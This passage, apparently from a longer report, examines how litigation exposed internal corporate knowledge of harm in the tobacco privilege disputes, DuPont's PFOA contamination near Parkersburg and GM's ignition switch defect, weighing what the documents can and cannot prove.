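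After inspecting samples of the indexes, Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ruled that the companies could keep their lawyers' opinions secret but had to hand over facts such as each document's date, author, recipient and title. He estimated that five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read even nine million pages at a page a minute. The dispute lasted sixteen months and involved eight orders and an unsuccessful appeal to the US Supreme Court. Once Minnesota had the indexes, the companies could no longer be vague about what they held. Their preparations for court had now helped their opponents twice, first by giving Williams access to the most damaging papers and then by producing an index of the rest.

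### The fight over privilege

The companies still claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents, and the court could learn little about them from the companies' lists. R.J. Reynolds described over 6,800 of the documents with phrases such as "scientific research". In March 1997 Fitzpatrick appointed a *special master*, a lawyer who does part of a judge's work, to examine the claims.

That spring Liggett, the smallest of the companies, settled with the state and gave up its privilege. The others objected to the release of some 2,400 Liggett papers, saying they shared the privilege. On 9 May Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had shown enough evidence of fraud for the crime-fraud exception to apply, unless the companies could rebut that evidence. He also decided that the special master should sort the documents by subject and read samples from each category, because reading everything would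 take one person more than six years.

The special master, Mark Gehan, started with the Liggett papers and recommended releasing 834 of them. Fitzpatrick agreed on 16 December 1997. At almost the same time, the companies surrendered the Liggett papers to Congressman Thomas Bliley, whose committee had subpoenaed them. Bliley put most of them on the internet, giving the public access to papers that discovery had given only to Minnesota's lawyers.

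Gehan then sampled the rest at random. He told the companies in advance which papers he had picked, and they promptly dropped many of their claims to those papers. He read them anyway, because skipping them would have let the companies skew the sample. In February 1998, during the trial, he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly one in six of those withheld. Fitzpatrick ordered the release on 7 March. The state's appeals court and then its Supreme Court declined to block the order, as did the US Supreme Court on 6 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* reported that the companies delivered 107 boxes to the state's lawyers that day and gave a second set to Bliley's committee.

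The industry said that the decision "eviscerates effective legal representation". It had wanted a judge to read every document before releasing it. With only samples reviewed, some honest legal advice may well have been released with the rest. Minnesota's Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility", but it expressly left open whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. But the companies had created much of the problem by claiming privilege so often. Gehan let them call witnesses to support the 230,000 claims, and they called none.

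The state had the new papers for about a month of the trial. On 8 May 1998, just before the jury was to begin deliberating, the companies settled. They agreed to pay Minnesota an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million, and to keep two document depositories open to the public, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England.

Ciresi and colleagues credit the revelations of 1994, including Williams's papers, with setting off the wave of state lawsuits. The leak could do that because it came quickly and did not need a judge's permission. But the leaked papers came from one corporate family, and someone had selected them. Forcing the companies to produce their documents took nearly four years, but it let researchers compare rivals. In 1970, for example, R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory where smoke had given mice emphysema, and dismissed 26 scientists. The company cited business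 reasons, but a memo in BAT's files attributed the closure to a complaint from the president of Philip Morris and to a tacit agreement among the American companies not to do such research in-house. Gehan found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of an agreement.

### Research that went through the lawyers

In 1970 David Hardy, whose law firm defended the industry for decades, told Brown & Williamson's general counsel that the effect on judge and jury "would undoubtedly be devastating" if a claimant could show that a company actually knew smoking was dangerous. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) studied how Brown & Williamson's lawyers dealt with that threat. According to Weiner, this *JAMA* paper and its companions showed that the company sent its most damaging research to its legal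 department and then claimed privilege for it.

An opponent can contest a claim of privilege only if it knows that the study exists. Frank Colby, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote more than 2,500 research reports that the company claimed were privileged because he was advising its lawyers. When Colby testified under oath, a lawyer suggested that his analyses had really been for the whole company. Colby answered only that his work on smoking and health "was channeled through the lawyers mostly".

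*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how lawyers also shaped outside research. The Council for Tobacco Research had an independent scientific board, but the industry's lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects". According to one Liggett document, a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it, and otherwise became a lawyers' project, whose results the companies could claim were privileged. In 1978 the chairman of the scientific board suggested renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

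Some of the hidden papers seem unremarkable now. For 43 years, R.J. Reynolds withheld "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", a 1955 report by its scientist Alan Rodgman. The report largely summarised studies that other scientists had already published, so it would have taught cancer researchers little, though it might have mattered more to the jury in 1960. Ciresi and colleagues believe that publishing it at the time would have had dramatic consequences.

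The evidence about motives is also uneven. Philip Morris dismissed Victor DeNoble, who studied nicotine, and shut down his programme in spring 1984. A law firm later wrote that the obvious conclusion was that an unfavourable legal analysis prompted this, but it dated the letter enclosing that analysis to July, after DeNoble had gone. The lawyers may have given the same advice earlier, since Philip Morris scientists had complained of pressure from lawyers in 1980, but the July letter cannot prove it.

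### Destroyed papers

Thomas Osdene, a director of research at Philip Morris, left a handwritten note about dealing with the company's laboratory in Cologne. He wrote that documents should go to Cologne and stay there, and that important letters could come to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about the note under oath, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

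Other papers record plans to clear files. At a 1986 meeting, BAT staff discussed destroying documents at the company's research centre. The chairman did not want to appear to have started a destruction policy only when lawsuits became likely, so they settled on a "spring clean" of loose papers instead. At R.J. Reynolds, somebody proposed to "invalidate" certain research reports and promised to remove them from the files once defending lawsuits required it. Teague believed that the company's general counsel had advised collecting and destroying his 1953 survey, although copies survived.

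These papers are better evidence that the companies meant to destroy documents than that they did so. Nobody can say how much they destroyed, because the best record of a successful clearance would have been destroyed too. Courts can only penalise companies for missing papers. American Tobacco never fully obeyed the orders to produce its research, so Fitzpatrick told the jury that it could assume the missing information was unfavourable. He also fined the company and Brown & Williamson, which had taken it over, a total of $500,000, a small sum compared with a settlement in the billions.

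### An archive that kept growing

In November 1998 another 46 states settled with the main companies in the Master Settlement Agreement, worth $206 billion over 25 years. It required the companies to put the documents from these cases on their own websites, so researchers no longer had to visit a warehouse in Minneapolis to read them. In 2001 an anti-smoking foundation gave the University of California, San Francisco, $15 million for a permanent online collection of the industry's files, housed at the library that had earlier fought to keep the leaked box.

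The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law, and in 2006 a judge ruled that they had deceived the public for years about the dangers of smoking. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the case required them to keep publishing the documents they produced in smoking and health lawsuits until 2021. Each new lawsuit therefore added to the public record, whereas most earlier releases had been single events. More research has since drawn on this collection than on any other industry's internal papers.

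The archive still has gaps, and some files remain closed as privileged or as trade secrets. Some of the documents it does hold don't fit the simplest version of the story. Elias and colleagues found that in the mid-1990s Philip Morris scientists privately doubted that nicotine alone explained why people smoke, and thought psychology and social habits mattered too. Their view was closer to the company's public position than one would expect from Yeaman's 1963 sentence, and many addiction researchers now hold a similar view. In 1996 the company privately concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good public health but did not appear to be good science. In 2000 it publicly agreed that nicotine was addictive. The racketeering suit was pending at the time, and the company's lawyers were arguing that its new candour made future fraud unlikely.

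## DuPont and PFOA: a farmer's lawsuit over dead cattle

Perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, is a soap-like chemical that DuPont began using in 1951 to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. It does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont's staff called it C8, after the eight carbon atoms in each molecule. DuPont bought it from 3M and used it mainly at Washington Works, a plant on the Ohio River near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

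Outsiders could read far less about PFOA than about asbestos or cigarettes. Two teams have since used DuPont's own files to work out what the company knew. *The Devil they Knew* (2023) is by three public health researchers, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, and *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026) is by a law professor and a finance professor, Shapira and Zingales. The last entry below comes from the newsroom Type Investigations.

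| Year | What DuPont had |
|---|---|
| 1961 | A toxicologist's report that chemicals of this kind enlarged rats' livers at low doses |
| 1970 | A memo describing C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled" |
| 1978 | Unusual liver readings in exposed workers |
| 1979 | Animal tests in which two dogs died after a single dose |
| 1981 | Birth defects in two babies of exposed workers |
| 1984 | C8 in local tap water |
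| 1988 | Evidence that C8 caused cancer in animals |
| 1991 | An estimate of 100 parts per billion of C8 in a stream where cattle drank |

Some of these signs were weaker than they first appear. The 1961 report covered several chemicals for dispersing Teflon, so 1970, when the memo was written, is a safer date for when DuPont knew about the risks of C8 itself. In 1978 the company's doctor was "disturbed" to find borderline liver readings in 60 per cent of 31 exposed workers, but he did not think them clinically significant and noted that the group was very small.

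The 1981 finding followed a warning from 3M that the young of exposed rats had eye defects. DuPont looked at the pregnancies of seven or eight of its own workers (accounts differ), and two of the babies had defects of the eyes or face. That is too few births to establish a cause, but DuPont had decided beforehand that a rate of one in five would be alarming. It moved women out of the C8 area but did not tell the authorities or the neighbouring towns what it had found. Gaber and colleagues also criticize an April 1981 notice assuring staff that DuPont knew of no birth defects from C8. According to the EPA, the company did not receive the blood results from pregnant workers until June, so whoever wrote the notice may not have had all the evidence.

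In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains around the plant, and the samples contained C8. The public supply in the Lubeck district held 1.5 parts per billion that year and 2.2 by 1988. DuPont's guideline for drinking water was 1 part per billion, but Type Investigations dates that guideline to 1991. If that date is right, these readings did not exceed any limit the company had set at the time.

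DuPont traced the contamination to sludge in three old ponds at the plant. To clean up the town's water, it dug up about 7,100 tons of the sludge and, with the state's permission, put it in an unlined landfill at Dry Run. DuPont had bought the land in the early 1980s from the Tennants, a family of cattle farmers, after promising them that nothing hazardous would go there. The family's cattle still drank from the creek below. By April 1990 the company knew that C8 was running out of the landfill into the creek at more than 100 times its drinking-water guideline.

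### From the creek to the regulators

Wilbur Tennant, a farmer, lost hundreds of cattle. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (The New York Times, 2016) describes the soapy froth in his film of the creek and his account of animals bleeding from the nose and mouth. Parkersburg's lawyers, politicians, journalists and vets had all turned him away by the time he called Robert Bilott in 1998. Bilott was a Cincinnati lawyer with a family connection to the area, and he had spent eight years defending companies like DuPont. He sued DuPont in federal court in 1999.

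For more than a year, Bilott could not say what had killed the cattle. None of the chemicals DuPont had told him about could explain the deaths. A joint study by DuPont and the EPA concluded that the Tennants had mismanaged their animals and found no sign of chemical poisoning. In 2000, one of the lawyers on the case came across a document that mentioned PFOA. Bilott's team then learned that 3M had just withdrawn a closely related compound from the market, and Bilott asked DuPont for everything it had on PFOA. DuPont refused. According to The New York Times, a court ordered it to comply that autumn, and dozens of boxes of unsorted papers began arriving at Bilott's office.

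Bilott put the documents in date order. On 6 March 2001 he wrote to the head of EPA, the US attorney general and several West Virginia officials, setting out what he had found in more than 110,000 pages (Bilott 2001). He asked EPA to stop DuPont from using C8 until the company could show that its use was safe. He also asked the agency to place his letter in one of its dockets, which are files on regulatory questions that the public can normally read.

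DuPont tried and failed to limit what Bilott could share, including by asking for gag orders. It settled with the Tennants later in 2001 for an undisclosed sum, but by then the regulators had Bilott's letter. Bernard Reilly, a DuPont lawyer who worked on the case, had warned plant managers in 1999 that Tennant "would crucify us before a jury". If DuPont had settled before the autumn of 2000, the boxes might never have left its offices.

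In November 1999, 3M had already told EPA about a study in which even monkeys on the lowest dose of C8 had liver damage, and one became so ill that researchers had to kill it. EPA asked DuPont in April 2000 how it used the chemical. In June, DuPont disclosed that it had released C8 into air, water and landfills, including Dry Run, but left out the monkey results. EPA received the data on pregnant workers only with Bilott's letter.

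### The water customers

In October 2000 the Lubeck water district wrote to its customers that their water contained PFOA and that this did not necessarily pose a health risk. A former DuPont public affairs manager later admitted under oath that the company had reviewed drafts of the letter. Joe Kiger, a gym teacher, nearly threw his copy away. After a friend developed cancer, he read it again and spent months asking officials about the chemical, until someone at EPA pointed him to Bilott. State law gave customers two years from the letter to sue.

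Bilott filed a class action in 2001 on behalf of people in six water districts, eventually some 70,000 or 80,000. They did not have to prove that they were ill, because West Virginia's highest court had just recognised *medical monitoring*, a claim that lets people recover the cost of health checks if a company has negligently exposed them to a dangerous substance. Few other states allowed such claims.

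Reilly had warned colleagues that anything they typed might reach the plaintiffs' lawyers. He then wrote about the case to his son from his work email, and Bilott obtained the messages in discovery. In 2001 Reilly explained that the company's test for C8 in water often detected only a quarter of the chemical present. "We have been telling the agencies results that are certainly low," he wrote. DuPont had switched to the laboratory with this less sensitive test in 1991, months after it found that Lubeck's water exceeded the company's guideline. In 2004 the West Virginia Supreme Court unsealed memos by DuPont's lawyers, making more of the company's legal advice public.

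Shapira and Zingales credit Reilly's emails with helping the class action survive DuPont's attempts to have it dismissed. But the emails, though candid, are limited evidence of what the company knew about illness. Reilly seems not to have seen much of the research on people, and in 1998 he did not believe that C8 harmed them.

### The duty to report

EPA brought its case in 2004 under the legal duty to report substantial risks. DuPont settled the next year for a penalty of $10.25 million and about $6.2 million of environmental projects. It was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but the total was less than a tenth of the theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the pregnancy data alone, and under 2 per cent of the $1 billion a year that products made with C8 brought in.

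The law had made it easy for chemical companies to keep quiet about risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, largely alone. EPA could demand tests or impose limits on them only if it had evidence of a serious risk, and the company usually held that evidence. A manager could also justify not reporting a worrying result by telling himself that the risk it showed was not "substantial". When EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, chemical companies sent in about 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Congress changed the law in 2016, and EPA must now assess older chemicals as well as new ones.

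### The C8 Science Panel

The class action ended in 2004 with an unusual settlement. Lawyers for both sides chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, to find out whether C8 was making people ill, and DuPont paid for their work. Class members could sue for injuries from a disease only if the panel found a probable link between that disease and C8. If it did, DuPont would also pay for medical monitoring and would not dispute in court that C8 could cause the disease.

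The panel needed people to study, so the claimants' side used settlement money to offer residents $400 each for a blood sample and an interview. About 69,000 people took part. The panel's work took eight years and cost around $33 million. By 2012 it had found probable links between C8 and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis (a bowel disease), high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In Little Hocking, Ohio, the district with the most C8 in its water, eight people had developed testicular cancer, about five times the number expected. A local doctor with one or two of these patients would have had no reason to suspect the tap water.

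David Savitz, one of the three, later said that better research would probably add some diseases to the list and remove others. The settlement does not allow the list to be changed.

About 3,500 people sued. After juries in the first few trials awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million, DuPont settled the rest in February 2017 for $670.7 million. By then it had moved its Teflon business into a separate company, Chemours. In 2023 DuPont, Chemours and Corteva, another company that came out of the old DuPont, agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals. EPA set its first binding limit for PFOA in drinking water in 2024, at 4 parts per trillion, which is 250 times stricter than DuPont's old guideline. It also listed PFOA as a hazardous substance, which makes it easier to sue polluters for cleanup costs. In 2025 the agency said it would keep the limit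 but planned to give suppliers until 2031 to meet it. Shapira and Zingales wrote in May 2026 that regulators around the world were still struggling with what to do about the chemical.

### Twenty-one years or forty

Gaber and colleagues set out to measure how far DuPont's and 3M's knowledge had been ahead of everybody else's. They read all 39 documents in a collection that Bilott had donated to the University of California, San Francisco, which also holds the tobacco papers. To find out what was public, they searched a database of medical research for papers published between 1940 and 2002 on the toxicity of PFOA and its relatives. They found 595, of which only 66 were published before 1980.

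"The Devil They Knew" gives two figures for the delay. It reports that the industry had several studies showing harm "at least 21 years" before public findings reported it, and that the companies knew C8 was toxic by 1970, forty years before the public health community did. The figures differ mostly because they use different end dates. The first is the minimum gap between the companies' internal studies and published reports of similar effects. The second runs from the 1970 memo to about 2011, when the Science Panel began to report harm in people.

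The forty-year figure runs from a 1970 memo summarising laboratory tests to a panel's study of tens of thousands of residents, so DuPont did not know in 1970 what the panel knew in 2011. Gaber and colleagues cite published animal studies from the 1980s that found liver damage and tumours. In the late 1980s one group of researchers warned that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk". If that warning counts as good public evidence, the warning delay from 1970 is a little under twenty years. For someone drinking Lubeck's water, the more useful interval is the sixteen years between DuPont's first positive samples and the water district's letter.

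The 39 documents are enough to prove that particular people at DuPont had particular results by a certain date. They cannot show how typical those results were of the company's research, because a lawyer who was suing DuPont gathered them. For the same reason, the absence of something from the documents is weak evidence that it did not happen. Gaber and colleagues found no sign in them that the companies had paid for favourable research and sent it to decision-makers, as cigarette companies did. But Shapira and Zingales describe a 2003 proposal to DuPont from a public relations firm, the Weinberg Group, to help publish reassuring papers and to hire leading scientists so that the other side could not hire them.

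### DuPont's account

DuPont maintained that C8 did no harm at the levels people encountered. In 1984 its managers recorded a consensus, based on the information available from DuPont and 3M, that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Twenty years later its chief executive, Charles Holliday, testified that he believed the chemical was safe in the way the company used it. DuPont also told residents near a new C8 plant in North Carolina that in more than 50 years it had seen no health effects in its workers.

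Some published research supported the company. A 1993 study of workers found no extra deaths from liver disease, and a 1996 study, which 3M paid for, found no obvious liver illness. Toxicologists had also long assumed that a small enough dose of almost anything is harmless. Shapira and Zingales, who strongly criticize DuPont, accept that its files contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt people. They add that the 1984 memo left out important findings, so some managers at the meeting may have known less than the company's scientists did.

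The company's failure to find out more is harder to defend. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". After that, the company could not fairly treat the lack of observed effects as reassuring.

### When polluting pays

The 1984 memo comes from a meeting called that May, after the tap-water results. The heads of DuPont's business units could stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on as before, and production more than doubled.

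Shapira and Zingales tried to work out whether this made financial sense. They converted later sums to their 1984 value, since a dollar due in thirty years is worth much less than a dollar today. Giving up C8 would have cost about $1.1 billion in profits. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total. On a deliberately low estimate, the pollution did $369 million of damage to the health of 70,000 neighbours, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for society as a whole.

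A company that cares only about its shareholders makes a different comparison. It will pollute if

B > π(L + R)

where B is what it gains by polluting, π is the probability, as its managers see it, that someone will detect and punish the pollution, L is the legal cost if that happens, and R is the business it loses through damage to its reputation.

Here B is the $19 million that DuPont saved by not building the incinerator. Its legal bills up to 2017 came to more than $1.1 billion, but most of that fell due in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 per cent a year, the interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the 2005 payments were worth about $67 million and the much larger 2017 settlement only about $31 million. L is therefore about $100 million. With R set at zero for simplicity, polluting was profitable if 19 > 100π, that is, if the managers put their chance of being caught and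 punished below 19 per cent.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If DuPont had expected to lose as much in business as in court, the threshold would have been about 9.5 per cent. With a discount rate of 13.5 per cent a year, a long-term interest rate from 1984 that also appears in the paper, it would have been about 27 per cent, because a higher rate further reduces the present value of distant penalties. The managers had little to fear for their own reputations, since 19 of the 29 directors of 1984 had died or retired by 2003, when the national press took up the story.

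Nobody knows whether DuPont's managers estimated the probability of punishment, or what figure they had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19 per cent because the punishment depended on four unlikely events: an industry lawyer took the farmers' side, a company lawyer put his thoughts in emails, West Virginia recognised medical monitoring claims, and the claimants spent settlement money on research. Even if each event had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four would have been about 6 per cent.

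That multiplication works only if the four events were independent, but Bilott was behind two of them. Three of the four mainly increased the punishment, after Tennant's cattle had already led Bilott to the chemical. The calculation also leaves out other ways the danger could have become public. 3M's report had prompted EPA to question DuPont months before Bilott got his boxes of company files. The chance of some exposure by about 2000 therefore looks higher than 6 per cent, although without those files it might have cost DuPont much less.

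A company can reduce the chance that people connect an illness to its chemical. About 85,000 chemicals are on the market, and a sick person is unlikely to suspect one that she has never heard of. DuPont used several different names for C8 in its reports to regulators. One of its lawyers held workshops on what not to write down. In 1994, executives received numbered copies of a memo on the chemical's effects and had to return them for shredding.

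In the model, secrecy that cut π from 30 to 10 per cent would have been worth $20 million to DuPont, slightly more than the cost of the incinerator. Doubling the penalties would have made the incinerator more attractive, but it would also have doubled the value of that secrecy. Shapira and Zingales therefore favour getting information out sooner over raising fines. They propose rewards for insiders who report pollution and a levy on legal settlements that require silence.

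## The GM ignition switch: an engineer compares two parts

The decisive evidence in the General Motors case was a part that a GM dealer sold over the counter for about $30, whereas Robert Bilott had needed DuPont's own files to find out what was in the creek.

A driver turns the ignition switch with the key. Inside the switch, a spring pushes a small plunger into a notch, called a *detent*, which holds the key in the "Run" position. GM's specification required a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from Run back to "Accessory". A 300-gram weight hanging five centimetres from the centre of the lock exerts about that much. The switches in the Saturn Ion, on sale from 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, on sale from 2004, needed less. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes. The module that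 fires the airbags also lost power, so they did not inflate if the car then crashed.

GM set out to build smoother ignition switches after customers complained about stiff, "cheap-feeling" ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How GM's ignition switch redesign went wrong*.

### Two halves of an explanation

GM admitted most of what follows in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). By 2001 some GM employees understood that the airbags would not work if the switch moved out of the Run position. In 2001 and early 2002 the supplier, Delphi, found that early versions of the switch failed the torque test. GM therefore had both facts needed to explain the airbag failures before it sold any cars with the switch, but different people knew them.

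Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it anyway. A stiffer version would have strained other parts of the switch, cost more and delayed production. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* reports that he signed one email to Delphi "tired of the switch from hell".

Drivers and GM's own staff soon reported stalls. The company opened an inquiry into the Cobalt in late 2004 and closed it in March 2005 because no remedy was "an acceptable business case". One rejected remedy was a key with a round hole instead of a slot, which would have given the key ring less leverage and cost less than a dollar a car. A committee that considered the remedies included people who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that, as Valukas explained, they could recognise effects on other functions, but apparently no one raised the airbags.

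Engineers believed that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the roadside, so they treated the fault as a matter of "customer satisfaction", which meant GM could decide whether to fix it based on cost. In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin offering a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. Only about 430 customers received one. The manager who controlled the bulletin's wording kept out the word "stall" to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so a dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin.

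Meanwhile, other GM staff were handling the crashes. In July 2005 a 16-year-old, Amber Rose, died in Maryland when the airbags in her Cobalt failed, and the car's data recorder showed that the key was in the Accessory position. In 2007 an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers began to keep a list of such cases. The Ion's recorder was less useful because it stopped recording once the car lost power. By early 2011 GM's lawyers knew that something odd about the ignition had caused several of the airbag failures, but nobody had connected it to the loose key.

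In spring 2012, a group of GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, and used these to measure the force needed to turn the key. One of the engineers then looked up the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and told his boss the next day that the switch was probably to blame. In May they went back with better instruments and confirmed it.

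### Brooke Melton's car

Brooke Melton, 29, died on 10 March 2010 after her 2005 Cobalt crossed the centre of a Georgia highway and another car struck it. Her parents' case was about her losing control of the car, and nobody claimed that the frontal airbag should have deployed. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, therefore had reason to pursue the stalling that GM's engineers had dismissed as a nuisance.

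Nine days before the crash, GM had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault, and the family's first expert, a car mechanic, suspected that fault was the cause. Tests and the data recorder ruled it out. The key had moved out of the Run position three or four seconds before the crash, according to Beasley Allen's *Complaint*, filed for the Meltons.

In October 2012 Cooper contacted Mark Hood, an engineer at a Florida firm who had once investigated failed aircraft parts for the US Navy. According to the New York Times account, as summarised by theodp on the technology site Slashdot in *An Engineer's Eureka Moment With a GM Flaw*, Hood photographed, X-rayed and dismantled Melton's switch without solving the puzzle, until he bought a $30 replacement and saw that the two differed. Hood's own account, in NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), describes a less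 sudden discovery and partly credits the mechanic, whose work had already suggested comparing old and new switches. A preliminary test showed that a switch from another 2005 Cobalt turned more easily than one from a dealer, and Hood tested Melton's switch only after that.

He then collected switches from wrecked Cobalts of the 2005 to 2008 model years and measured the torque of each. In December 2012 he tested Melton's switch and a replacement with a GM engineer, Ebram Handy, present. The torque of Melton's switch was well below GM's minimum, and the replacement was much stiffer. Hood said that once he had the switches apart, it was "pretty obvious" that someone had changed the plunger, which was longer in the new ones. His firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), made X-ray and CT images in which a non-engineer can find the plunger.

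On 13 February 2013 a judge ordered GM to hand over its documents on the design and testing of the switch. According to the Meltons' lawyers, two weeks later GM produced what it said was everything, but the documents included nothing about a change to the switch. On 29 April the lawyers questioned DeGiorgio under oath. He agreed that the plunger in the photograph of the newer switch looked taller, but said he knew of no change and that GM had certainly not approved one. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He has said that he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to leave it to the legal department.

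GM hired its own expert, who confirmed Hood's finding by July. The company's outside lawyers warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective and might well believe that GM had ignored it for nine years. At the end of August GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million. Delphi sent written proof of the change only in late October, and in November GM put the matter into its formal recall process, after 804 days of investigation. That month GM told NHTSA that its committees took an average of 13 days to reach a decision once a matter entered that process, but this decision took 87 days. GM announced a recall of about 700,000 cars on 7 February 2014 and had expanded it to more than two million by March.

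### One number for two parts

DeGiorgio had authorised the longer plunger in April 2006. GM normally gives a redesigned part a new number, but he told Delphi to keep the old one, so nobody could tell a safe switch from a dangerous one without opening it.

The unchanged part number misled the GM staff who were looking into the problem. The engineer keeping the list of airbag failures saw that they stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether the switch had changed. When GM staff asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he denied that it had. He denied it again in early 2012 to an investigator who had measured a jump in torque in cars built from some point in 2006. Without a new part number as evidence of a change, the investigator could not explain the increase. GM then spent months looking for the cause, because staff wanted to explain to NHTSA why only the older cars were affected.

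Even with the part number unchanged, someone who thought to search GM's internal notes could have found the change. A note from March 2007 on a different problem with the Ion mentions that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force. DeGiorgio has said under oath that he does not remember authorising the change or deciding to keep the number. If he wanted to hide the fault, keeping the number was a poor way to do it, because customers who ordered a switch for a 2005 Cobalt then received the new design, which is how Hood came to have both versions.

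### What the police and the regulator had

In October 2006 two teenage girls died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin. Keith Young, a state trooper, found that the key was in the Accessory position and the airbags had not deployed. He searched NHTSA's public complaints and found five about Cobalts that had stalled on the road, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the key or key chain. He also found GM's bulletin. In February 2007 he reported that the key had slipped to Accessory, which disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University, which NHTSA had commissioned to study the crash, reached the same conclusion that April.

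Young told NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'* that he had met the agency's contract investigator in November 2006 and later sent him the recorder data. He assumed somebody was dealing with it. An electronic copy of Young's report reached GM in 2007, but no engineer working on the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

By the Center for Auto Safety's (2014) count, GM also sent NHTSA 19 summary reports between 2004 and 2007 of deaths involving components that a failing switch was likely to affect. NHTSA asked for the underlying records for 17 of them, including the one on the Wisconsin crash. An exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) includes an agency file, dated 5 September 2007, on frontal airbags that had failed in Cobalts and Ions. Still, the agency never opened a formal investigation that could have led to a recall.

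The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) announced the findings of the majority's staff, who blamed both the agency and the company. Cheers & Gears' *House Report Raps NHTSA's Knuckles Over GM Ignition Switch* quotes the staff as calling NHTSA's failure to explore the theory "inexcusable" after its own contractors had spelled it out. The staff also found that agency employees did not understand how safety systems had evolved. Someone who thinks of an airbag as a device that a crash sets off would see little significance in the position of the key. GM's engineers had made much the same mistake, even though they had better access to the wiring diagrams.

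### Incompetence or a cover-up

Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). He wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not identify who had made the decisions. GM dismissed 15 employees.

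Valukas's account explains the years before 2011 fairly well, but he was not a neutral party. In 2015 he helped represent GM in its agreement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety accused him of omitting evidence on stalling, including a safety recall of two other models. A senior GM committee had approved that recall in May 2004, months before the first Cobalt inquiry, because the models could stall. When NHTSA surveyed their owners, all 76 said that stalling was a safety hazard. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group also said that Valukas had collected no documents on why GM chose a short plunger in 2001 when a longer one was available.

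Documents that GM gave to Congress showed that DeGiorgio had ordered the change he denied, so the Meltons reopened their case in 2014. GM settled it again the next year on undisclosed terms. Cooper told reporters, "It wasn't incompetence. It was a cover-up," according to the ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the switch defect from spring 2012 onward. GM admitted that its staff had kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they prepared answers for NHTSA and the press. In October 2012, those staff had assured NHTSA that GM's recall process was prompt. Until 2013, dealers sold used Cobalts with a GM certificate that covered the ignition. The company forfeited $900 million.

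The law probably helps explain the 2012 date. Failing to report a known defect was not a crime in itself, so prosecutors needed evidence that people had understood the danger and hidden it. GM had also gone bankrupt in 2009, and the agreement specifies that the new company does not accept responsibility for what the old one did. The removal of the word "stall" from the 2005 bulletin is good evidence that someone intended to keep something from NHTSA before 2012, though the manager who removed it seems not to have known about the airbags.

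Each reading gives a different delay before the recall.

| What counts as GM knowing | Date | Delay until February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| DeGiorgio approves a switch that fails its specification | early 2002 | 12 years |
| GM had a duty to report the defect, according to the Meltons' lawyers | February 2005 | 9 years |
| GM has the trooper's report in its files | 2007 | about 7 years |
| Engineers trace the airbag failures to the loose switch | spring 2012 | about 20 months |
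| The chief executive learns of the problem, according to Valukas | December 2013 | about 2 months |

The best date for GM's knowledge of the airbag danger is 2007. GM had a report that explained the fault, and on 11 June that year the head of its defect investigation group answered NHTSA's questions about the crash. It is unclear whether she had read the report. The danger of stalling was secret for less time, because newspapers covered it in June 2005. GM acknowledged then that a driver could knock the key out of Run, but said that this was not a safety problem.

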